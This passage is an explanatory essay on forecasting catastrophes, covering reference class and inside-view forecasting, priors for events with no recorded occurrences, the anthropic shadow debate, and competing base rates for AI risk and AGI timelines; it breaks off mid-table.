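# Base rates and causal arguments in forecasts of catastrophe, and why forecasters who use them disagree

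## The outside view and the inside view

A forecast of catastrophe is an estimate of how likely a disaster is within a given period, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic from an engineered pathogen or the loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Some forecasters start from the historical record and ask how often such events have happened. Others work out what steps would lead to the event and how likely each step is. The two methods can give answers that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. In a 2023 study, a group worried about AI and a group doubtful of the danger debated the risk. By the end, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the doubtful group. At least part of that gap seems to come from a disagreement about which method to trust.

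A probability forecast puts a number on the chance that an event will happen within a given period, such as "a 5% chance of war by 2030". Suppose a homeowner wants to forecast the chance that her house will flood next year. She finds 100 houses at the same height above the same river and learns that three of them flood in a typical year. Those houses are her reference class, the set of past cases from which she takes a frequency, and that frequency, 3%, is the base rate. If she adopts 3% as her forecast, she is taking the outside view, also known as reference class forecasting. She could instead study how her own house might flood. Heavy rain would have to fall on wet ground, the river would have to rise above the levee or break it, and the water would have to reach her door. That sequence is a causal pathway, and a forecast based on it, or on anything else particular to her house, is an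 inside view.

### The curriculum committee

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to explain the difference between the outside view and the inside view. Kahneman had joined a team of academics and teachers who were writing a curriculum for a new high-school subject in Israel. Each member estimated on a slip of paper how many months the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall similar teams at the same stage and say how much longer they had needed.

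The expert answered, with some discomfort, that about 40% of those teams had given up. The others, as far as he could recall, had all taken between seven and ten years. He said the present team was no better than they had been, and if anything slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on. It finished eight years later, and hardly any school used the result.

The expert had made two forecasts of the same thing. His written estimate was similar to everyone else's, although he already knew about the other teams. The shortest time in his reference class was nearly three times the longest time on any slip, and no written estimate included the chance that the team would never finish.

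Kahneman did not regard the story as proof. In an account in McKinsey Quarterly, he called the accuracy of the outside forecast in this case "surely a fluke". He argued more generally that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and can show that an inside forecast is not even close. He also allowed for adjusting a forecast to the particulars of a case. For example, someone guessing a woman's height should start with the average for women in her city, then adjust upward on learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team.

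The distinction is older than its present names. Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote about it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and published a paper of the same title in 1979. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, recounts that they described an "internal approach to prediction", in which a planner attends to the parts of the problem at hand and neglects the distribution of outcomes in similar cases. They thought this neglect was perhaps the major source of error in forecasting. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, used the phrase "inside view" and tied it to a habit of treating each problem as unique, which leads forecasters to anchor on plans and scenarios and become too optimistic.

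### Evidence from ordinary forecasts

Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, and later writers extended it to costs, risks and benefits. In one experiment Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. Students who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores gave an average prediction 20% lower, which was still too high. Most such experiments used students and simple tasks, and Flyvbjerg considers it an open question how far the results apply to real projects.

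In his 70 years of data on real projects, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and roads 20.4% more, with no improvement over time. None of the several hundred forecasts that he and his colleagues reviewed was a reference class forecast. His remedy is to pick a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, and place the new project in it. The class for British roads held 172 completed projects. A road planner who accepts a 50% chance of going over budget adds 15% to the estimate, and one who accepts only a 20% chance adds 32%. For rail, the figures are 40% and 57%.

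The first recorded use came in October 2004, when the consultants Ove Arup reviewed a plan for an Edinburgh tram line. The promoter had put the base cost at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail figures and estimated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £400 million for an 80% chance.

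These records show clearly that the conventional forecasts were biased. They are weaker evidence that the corrected forecasts were accurate, because Flyvbjerg, who helped develop the British figures, described in 2006 how officials applied them but not how the projects turned out. He attributes the overruns partly to honest optimism and partly to what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters quote a low cost to win funds. A reference class corrects for both without distinguishing between them. That is useful to a treasury, but it means the size of the correction does not measure how much an honest forecaster errs when taking the inside view.

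Better evidence on honest forecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year they named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. They also gave some volunteers, chosen at random, a training module that took less than an hour and taught, among other things, the use of base rates and "comparison classes". *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over the control group, with gains in all four years.

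It is harder to say how much of that gain came from the outside view, because the module taught everything together. Trained forecasters labeled many of their written explanations with the principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. But Kokotajlo suggests that questions with a good reference class may simply be easier. The project also did not teach forecasters to rely on the outside view alone. Tetlock advises starting with it and then adjusting cautiously for the particulars of the case. Superforecasters often combine several reference classes before adjusting.

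Nobody in these studies had to estimate the chance of something that had never happened, or that happens once in a thousand years. Most of the tournament's questions were about events more than a month and less than a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%. Construction projects take longer, but hundreds of them have finished and left accounts. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any precedent.

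Planners imagine success too easily, but people who think about disasters may have the opposite bias and imagine each disaster too easily. Kokotajlo once answered a series of questions on a forecasting site about the probability of human extinction from various causes, noticed that his answers would add up to more than 100%, and had to scale them all down.

### Forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

Longer forecasts that can be scored are rare. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, has the best set. It revisits predictions that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and that became fully checkable in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them specialists in the subject and the rest well-educated generalists. In both years they estimated how likely each of about 20 states was to declare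 itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated how likely secession, war or negotiation was to change the borders of particular states.

The researchers chose subjects that change, but slowly. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%) resolved as yes. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For comparison, they scored a rule that always predicted no change and another that always predicted the base rate. The second rule had an unfair advantage because it used the frequency later observed, which was not known when the forecasts were made.

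| Questions | Years ahead | Always no change | Always the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

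Specialists clearly beat generalists in forecasts about nuclear weapons, and they did so with a lower rate of false alarms. Events that specialists put above 50% failed to happen 23% of the time, against 45% for generalists. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders. Both groups still did better than the base rate there, so knowing something about the individual states helped, but writing professionally about secession did not help further.

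A single base rate for nuclear proliferation gives Pakistan and Sweden the same probability, and the specialists did better by using causal arguments to tell them apart. One of them wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, that sanctions could not overcome nationalist passions in South Asia and North Korea, and that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters might reproduce such judgments by asking a few questions: whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it perceives a threat to its existence, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. Their tentative explanation for the contrast with borders is that the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood science, while nobody has comparably firm principles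 for predicting when a border will move. If this is right, the inside view is about as reliable as the causal knowledge behind it.

The study has weaknesses, most of which Tetlock and colleagues list themselves. The samples were small (only four of the participants in 1988 were nuclear specialists), and participants spent about a minute on each state. The answer scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, which is a serious defect for studying rare events because anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to write 0 or 10%. Zero made up 65% of all answers.

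The 1997 group also estimated how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for ten years and 11% for 25 years, while generalists gave 13% and 18%. No such use occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' Brier score became 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. Since one event would have reversed the ranking, the specialists' better score on this question is rather weak evidence of skill.

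The two groups gave nearly the same estimates for a century, 40% and 42%. Long periods are also difficult to forecast because small yearly risks accumulate. If the chance in each year is *f* and the years are independent, the chance over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, so 1% a year becomes 63.4% over a hundred years. On the nuclear-status and border questions, participants mostly raised their estimates for longer periods by less than their own five-year estimates implied. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

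### How the term drifted

Kahneman's outside view required a set of past cases and a count of their outcomes. People now use the term more loosely, particularly in arguments about AI. They say "on the outside view" when they extrapolate a trend, when they defer to a survey of experts or a market price, and when a claim merely strikes them as too much like science fiction. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on an effective altruism discussion site, also lists the senses of a judgment that takes account of other people's disagreement and a third-person look at one's own situation. It adds that some writers want to retire both terms.

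They complain that a listener who hears "the outside view says 1%" cannot tell whether the number comes from a dataset or only from a feeling that the event would be strange, and that the good record of reference classes leads people to trust methods with no such record. Even careful writers use the term loosely. Simple trend extrapolations beat every human expert in an earlier Tetlock tournament, and Kokotajlo's 2019 review counts this as strong evidence for the outside view, but a trend follows one case through time and does not give a frequency across many cases. Flyvbjerg praises the $20 billion estimate for the Apollo programme, which NASA's leadership reached by raising the engineers' figure of $13 billion, but he cites no class of past programmes to support the increase. The increase may have been excellent judgment, but it was not a reference class forecast.

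Some people think the term "outside view" is still usable. Listeners can ask which past cases a speaker has in mind, and speakers can say "an" outside view, since an event usually fits several reference classes. The evidence on accuracy applies to the narrow meaning, so from here on "outside view" means only an estimate of an event's probability from how often it happened in similar past cases. Extrapolation, deference and distrust of strange claims are called by those names.

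## What a record without a catastrophe can show

A base rate is calculated from a count of past events, and for the worst catastrophes that count is often zero. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. One was a nuclear catastrophe, meaning the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In their written arguments the forecasters most often put its base rate at zero, but they disagreed about what that implied. Some applied a statistical rule for events that have never occurred, and others described no method.

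An event that has never been recorded may still be possible. How far a run of years without a catastrophe should lower a forecast depends on its length and on what the forecaster believed before seeing the record. Physicists have the same problem when a detector records no events. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics and concluded that the calculation has to start from a prior, the probability assigned before considering the evidence.

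### What 81 quiet years rule out

The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year, if it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is *f* every year, the chance of *n* years in a row without the event is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For the use of a nuclear weapon in war, which last happened in August 1945, *n* is 81.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002 |
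| 5% | 0.016 |
| 1% | 0.44 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 |

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Eighty-one years without a catastrophe are 59 times as probable if the annual hazard is 0.1% as if it is 5%, which is strong evidence against 5%. They are only 2.1 times as probable at 0.1% as at 1%. A forecaster who thought those two hazards equally likely should now give 0.1% a probability of 68%. One who favoured 1% by ten to one should still favour it by nearly five to one. A record without a catastrophe would have to last about 254 years to favour 0.1% over 1% by ten to one.

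The distinction matters for a forecast because a steady hazard of 1% a year gives a 52% chance of an event over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, while one of 0.1% gives a 7% chance.

Some of the forecasters in the tournament used the rule of three, which puts an upper limit of 3/*n* on the annual hazard after *n* years without a catastrophe. A hazard that high would leave the record empty only about one time in twenty. For 81 years the limit is 3.7%. Using this limit as an estimate can mislead, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at 3 in 13,000. Since the disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, Casey would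 then have had only about a 2% chance of being ill. A false-positive rate of zero, the observed frequency, would have made her illness certain. The three statisticians consulted medical experts, chose a prior, and estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000, which raised Casey's chance of being ill to about 5%, more than twice what the rule of three had implied.

### How the prior changes the answer

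The oldest method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every hazard *f* between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After *n* quiet years, the forecaster weights each *f* by (1 − *f*)^*n*, the chance of that record if the hazard is *f*. The new estimate is the weighted average of *f*. To calculate it, the forecaster divides the integral of *f*(1 − *f*)^*n* from 0 to 1, which is 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), by the integral of (1 − *f*)^*n* over the same range, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The result is 1/(*n* + 2), or 1/83 after 81 quiet years, about 1.2%.

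This is a special case of Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The philosopher John Norton recounts that Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, counted 5,000 years of history as an unbroken run of successes, and expressed the answer as a bet.

A common alternative to the uniform prior is the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to 1/√(*f*(1 − *f*)), so it puts more weight on hazards near 0 and near 100%. Both belong to the beta family, where a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* more trials without an event, the estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1) and the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5), so the Jeffreys estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1). After 81 years that is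 0.61%, about half the uniform estimate.

To forecast the next 74 years from the uniform prior, the forecaster multiplies the chances that each year stays quiet, which are 82/83 for the first year, 83/84 for the second and so on up to 155/156. Almost everything cancels, leaving 82/156, or 53%, so the chance of an event by 2100 is about 47%. A fixed hazard of 1.2% a year would give 59%. The uniform prior gives a lower figure because each further quiet year would lower the estimated yearly chance.

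A chance of nearly one in two seems high after a record with no catastrophe, and most of it comes from the uniform prior. Someone who held that prior in 1945 would have expected an average yearly hazard of 50% and given 81 quiet years a chance of only 1 in 82, which few people would have accepted. A forum post, *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, objects that the uniform prior gives a hazard between 0 and 0.01% the same probability as one between 34.56% and 34.57%, although many processes succeed only rarely and belong in the lower range. Another post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, attributes the rule's overestimates for unprecedented events to the 50% chance it gives the first period, and recommends a lower starting figure based on similar cases or common sense.

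The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a variant of the rule of succession that allows for a hazard of exactly zero. As *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* explains, the variant multiplies the usual chance that an unbroken run continues, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), by (*n* + 3)/(*n* + 2). The same formula results from putting half the prior probability on "this can never happen" and spreading the other half uniformly over chances from 0 to 1. After 81 years without the event, a forecaster who starts with that prior is 98.8% sure that the event is impossible. The prior may suit a speculative disaster in physics, but it is hard to defend for nuclear war, since the weapons exist and the United States has already used two.

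| Prior | Average yearly hazard before the record | Average yearly hazard after 81 quiet years | Chance of an event in the next 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.2% | 47% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.61% | 28% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.55% | 29% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.093% | 6.4% |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.01% | 0.0099% | 0.73% |
| Haldane's variant | 25% | 0.015% | 0.57% |

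Every forecaster in the table has used the same evidence correctly. The 81 years without a catastrophe cut the estimate from the uniform prior by a factor of about 40, because most of that prior's probability was on hazards too high to fit the record. The same 81 years hardly change the estimate of someone who already thought the hazard was about 0.1%.

Another defect of the uniform prior is that its answer depends on the length of a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists studying a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the record as a single quiet decade and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33%. The other treats it as ten quiet years and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't use trials. After *T* years without an event, the chance of one in the next *t* years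 is 1 − 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). For 81 quiet years and the next 74, this gives 48%. They first tried a prior that treats all time scales alike, but with no events on record it gave a future chance of zero. Their formula avoids this by, in effect, adding one imaginary event to the record. They warn that it gives poor guidance when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

Once events have occurred, the choice of prior matters less. Sevilla and Erdil compared the scale-free prior with Laplace's rule in forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile up to 2030. Using the last three earthquakes, the scale-free prior gave 62% and Laplace's rule gave 76%. Using the last 14, they gave 56% and 60%.

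When a record contains no events, a forecaster has to base the prior on other evidence. Winkler and colleagues give a medical example. Doctors know that an older contrast agent, a substance injected before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has reacted. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8%, and a uniform prior gives an estimate of 0.59%. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with an average of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the new rate was below 0.75%. Their estimate after 167 patients was 0.022%. A Beta(1, *b*) prior with the same average would have given 0.12%, so the shape of a prior matters as well as its average. They argue that a forecaster should state what she actually believes, because the supposedly neutral priors differ from one another and put half their probability on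 hazards above 50%.

It is easier to be candid about the prior for a new contrast agent than for a nuclear war or a new technology. The old agent is an obvious source for the new agent's prior, but forecasters disagree about which cases are comparable to a catastrophe.

### When the hazard changes or the years are not alike

All these estimates assume the same hazard in every year, past and future. If the hazard varied, the record limits only its average. For example, if the hazard was 5% in ten of the 81 years and 0.1% in the other 71, the chance of no catastrophe in the whole period would be 56%, higher than with a steady 1% hazard. A record without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with one very dangerous decade. If that danger has since passed, 1/83 is too high an estimate for next year. If the danger is only now beginning, even a long record of past years is poor evidence about it.

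The trials also have to be comparable. Counting years makes sense if the danger is spread evenly over them. But suppose that a catastrophe can start only in a serious crisis, and that the 81 years contained eight. The record then has eight trials, and the uniform prior gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next crisis. If eight more crises occur by 2100, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 47%, as before. If 20 occur, it is 69%. Forecasters who study close calls are partly trying to count such trials.

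The starting date can also distort the count. The 81-year record begins just after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If a forecaster uses an event to set the start of a record, the record is certain to include that event, so Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving it out of the count. Counting the two bombings as one event would raise their formula's estimate for the next 74 years from 48% to 73%.

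When a technology does not exist yet, *n* is 0, so the likelihood (1 − *f*)^0 equals 1 for every hazard and the prior does not change. The uniform and Jeffreys formulas both give 50% for the first year because that is the mean of each prior. A short record adds little information. Three years without a catastrophe are only 1.13 times as probable at an annual hazard of 1% as at 5%. Forecasters therefore cannot refute a high estimate for a new technology by pointing out that nothing has happened so far, or support one by citing Laplace's rule.

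### Whether our survival filters the record

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is misleading about the worst disasters because no historian could ever find a catastrophe that killed everyone. In their simplest model, *P* is the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some past period and *Q* is the chance that humans survive it. They set *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1, values that roughly correspond to a huge volcanic eruption.

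If an eruption strikes 100 of 200 inhabited planets like Earth and leaves survivors on ten of the 100, people remain alive on 110 planets, ten of which have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times its frequency of one in eleven among planets that still have people. In general, the ratio of the true chance to the observed frequency is (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*, where *P* is the chance of an eruption and *Q* is the chance that people survive one. The ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no reliable estimate for an event that would certainly destroy humanity.

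Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical collapse of the physical vacuum, which would destroy the Earth and which some physicists feared a particle collider might trigger. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without disaster. Ćirković and colleagues reject that argument because nobody would be here to notice if a disaster had happened. For other hazards, scientists can look beyond the Earth's own past, for example by finding asteroids with telescopes or observing how often stars explode in distant galaxies. The filter mainly affects hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors, that are still poorly understood, and whose frequency scientists infer mostly from traces on Earth.

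In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) tested how much the filter could distort one estimate. The estimate starts from the fact that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes produce extinction at a constant yearly rate *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*), the continuous version of the formula for quiet years. The probability of surviving 200,000 years is 0.1 at a rate of 1 in 87,000 and one in a million at a rate of 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the rate that gives a probability of 0.1 to 1 in 870,000.

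They then supposed that humans could study their own past only after some further step, such as developing language or science. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, this requirement weakens the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is. If extinction rates were high, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would have taken the step unusually early, and would look back on perhaps a thousand years of history instead of 200,000. Humanity's long survival would stop being evidence against high rates only if the step took a fixed time close to 200,000 years, with almost no chance of happening earlier. The researchers consider that implausible because advanced tools and artwork appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western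 Asia.

Evidence from other species supports their limits and is less affected by the filter. The highest typical extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species each year, and the median species in the human family tree lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions occur every 17,000 years, almost as often as the loosest limit would allow extinctions to occur. But human communities in South Africa thrived after such an eruption 74,000 years ago.

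The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. They can't be used to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons, but they can show how much modern conditions would have to raise an older risk for it to reach a given level. For a natural disease to have a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 of causing extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the tightest limit is right.

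Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the filter needs no correction, because our survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. Suppose that people look back over 11 periods, find one eruption and know that each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone. The chance of an eruption is either 1/2 or 1/11 per period. If we take survival for granted, finding only one eruption favours 1/2 by about 4 to 1, since survivors would tend to have had few eruptions whatever the true rate. But the chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.39 if the rate is 1/11 and 0.0014 if it is 1/2, which favours 1/11 by about 280 to 1. Combining the two ratios favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1.

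If each period has probability *P* of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*, then the probability that *k* eruptions occur in *n* periods and life survives them all is proportional to *P*^*k* (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *k*) *Q*^*k*. When *Q* is known, the last factor is the same for every value of *P* and drops out, leaving the formula for coin tosses. The best estimate of *P* is therefore the observed frequency, *k*/*n*. Ćirković and colleagues have the same product in their general model, so the dispute is over whether survival should be included in the evidence.

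Thomas defends counting our survival as evidence with a story about Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions, and studies the Earth. She could have found the Earth dead, so she can clearly use its survival as evidence. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate of how often volcanoes erupt. The same reasoning removes the correction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who treat the fact that humans became able to study their past as background. Thomas counts that fact as evidence too, which restores the original limits even if the ability takes a fixed time to develop.

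The argument is persuasive, but it depends on a contested premise about probability. Thomas assumes that Jill should match her beliefs to the known chances once she knows who and where she is. Some philosophers would match them earlier, when a person knows only that she exists and could be anyone. The number of people in each possible world can then affect the calculation. Thomas acknowledges that this question is unsettled. It matters most for events that nobody could survive. For vacuum collapse, Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead of the direct record of survival, and inferred with 95% confidence that the typical time between collapses is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas's direct use of survival gives a lower bound of 4.5 billion years.

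For events that leave survivors, the disagreement has little effect. The ratio in the model by Ćirković and colleagues can never exceed 1/*Q*, so if nine catastrophes out of ten leave survivors, the observed frequency is too low by a factor of at most 1.11. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, as an illustration, that 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction, which would make the factor at most 1.001. In the 81-year example, correcting for survival would then change the estimated hazard by at most about a thousandth of its value, while moving from the uniform prior to Beta(1, 9999) changes it by a factor of about 120.

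## Which past cases count, and the problem AI poses

A prior for an unprecedented catastrophe usually comes from cases that seem comparable. But almost any event is comparable to several sets of cases, and each set may give a different frequency. In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the logician John Venn supposed that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics can be true, but a doctor who knows only these two figures cannot tell John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, whether to move there.

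Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach advised forecasters to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, if enough cases are on record. The trade-off is that a narrower class has more similar members but fewer of them.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that nobody can avoid the reference class problem by treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies, because they still have to decide which features of a case should shape the belief. Theories that escape the problem, he says, do so by leaving it unclear why a probability should guide anyone's decisions. He recommends treating every probability as conditional. For example, a patient named Smith has one chance of recovery given that he is English and another given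 that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his "real" chance. Hájek concedes that Smith still doesn't know which figure to act on.

The reference class problem is less severe when a forecaster makes many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers can find the groups for which its forecasts are wrong and correct those forecasts. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem efficiently in such settings, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

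Reichenbach's narrowest class for the development of machines more capable than humans would contain earlier cases in which a species built something more capable than itself. No such cases are known, so forecasters who want a base rate for an AI catastrophe have to use a wider class, and they disagree about which one.

### Four comparisons for AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on a 2023 debate between concerned and skeptical forecasters, traces part of the gap between the two groups to the choice of which past cases count. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that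 humans would go on living beside machines smarter than themselves.

An extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability, so the two groups disagreed about the prior. Simple counts show how much base rates differ between the candidate reference classes.

| Class | Count | Chance it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Years of human existence | No extinction in 200,000 years | 0.04% for extinction by 2100 |
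| Species that met a more intelligent one | Most large mammals of the Americas died out, but few mammal species overall | From a few percent to well over 50%, with no date |
| Technologies that people feared | None of them destroyed humanity | 8% for the next one if the list has 10 entries, 1% if it has 100 |
| Jumps in economic growth | Farming and industry, in about 10,000 years | 1.5% for another jump by 2100 |

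The first figure covers the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 and comes from Sevilla and Erdil's formula for an event that has never happened. It is close to the skeptics' median forecast, which began at 0.10%. But no machine could outthink people during those 200,000 years, so that record can limit estimates of the risk from AI only if AI is the same kind of hazard as volcanoes.

The second class includes actual extinctions. The concerned group pointed out that on most continents, large mammals often died out after humans arrived. The frequency depends heavily on which animals a forecaster counts. Large mammals fared far worse in the Americas than in Africa, where they had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, and most small species survived everywhere. Changes in climate may also have contributed to some of the losses. The extinctions took centuries or millennia, so even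 a high frequency is weak evidence about the risk by 2100. One member of the concerned group lowered his or her estimate during the project after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans arose.

The skeptics' examples of feared technologies included the Y2K fault, which people worried would make computers that stored years as two digits fail on 1 January 2000. None of these technologies destroyed humanity, so the figures in the table come from the uniform prior and the length of the list. Anyone can lengthen the list by adding minor scares, or shorten it by counting only dangers that experts took seriously. The harmless passing of Y2K also does not show that the fear was baseless, because programmers spent years repairing the fault before the date arrived.

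A related reference class consists of past arguments. One concerned participant, when asked for the skeptics' best points, noted that long chains of reasoning without direct evidence, built on vague concepts such as "intelligence", have often turned out wrong. Forecasters can apply this class to AI without needing earlier cases of AI. However, nobody has a list of these arguments and their outcomes, so the class gives a reason for doubt but doesn't show how often such arguments fail.

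Past jumps in economic growth are evidence about how quickly AI could transform the economy. A third jump in this century looks unlikely to a forecaster who counts only two in 10,000 years, but one who treats farming, industry and AI as a sequence of ever faster phases, as the economist Robin Hanson has, will expect it sooner. Even a confident forecast of a jump would not settle how likely a catastrophe is. Ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while eight would lower it and four would not change it.

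The prior matters because neither side has evidence strong enough to overwhelm it. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 0.04% probability that AI will cause extinction, then sees evidence 100 times as probable if it will as if it won't. Her estimate rises to 3.8%. Another forecaster starts at 50% and sees equally strong evidence against extinction, and his estimate falls to 1%. Both have updated correctly, and she is now more worried than he is. With weaker evidence, they would mostly keep the estimates they took from their reference classes.

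### Semi-informative priors

A forecaster can first ask when the technology will arrive, which is an easier question. Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as software that could match any human at almost every kind of mental work without costing more. He dated the start of the effort to build AGI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. His basic model treats each calendar year since then as a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

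Laplace's rule of succession applies in that setting, but Davidson found severe problems with using it directly. He replaced its 50% chance of success in the first year with a lower first-trial probability, which he chose using common sense and the record of earlier technological developments. *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains that the estimate also depends on the number of virtual successes, which determines how quickly failures lower it.

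With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of *p*, and *n* failed trials, the chance of success within the next *t* trials is *t*/(1/*p* − 1 + *n* + *t*). Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. The table uses the formula for a forecaster at the end of 2020, after 64 failed trials.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% |
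| 1/100 | 8.9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 18% |
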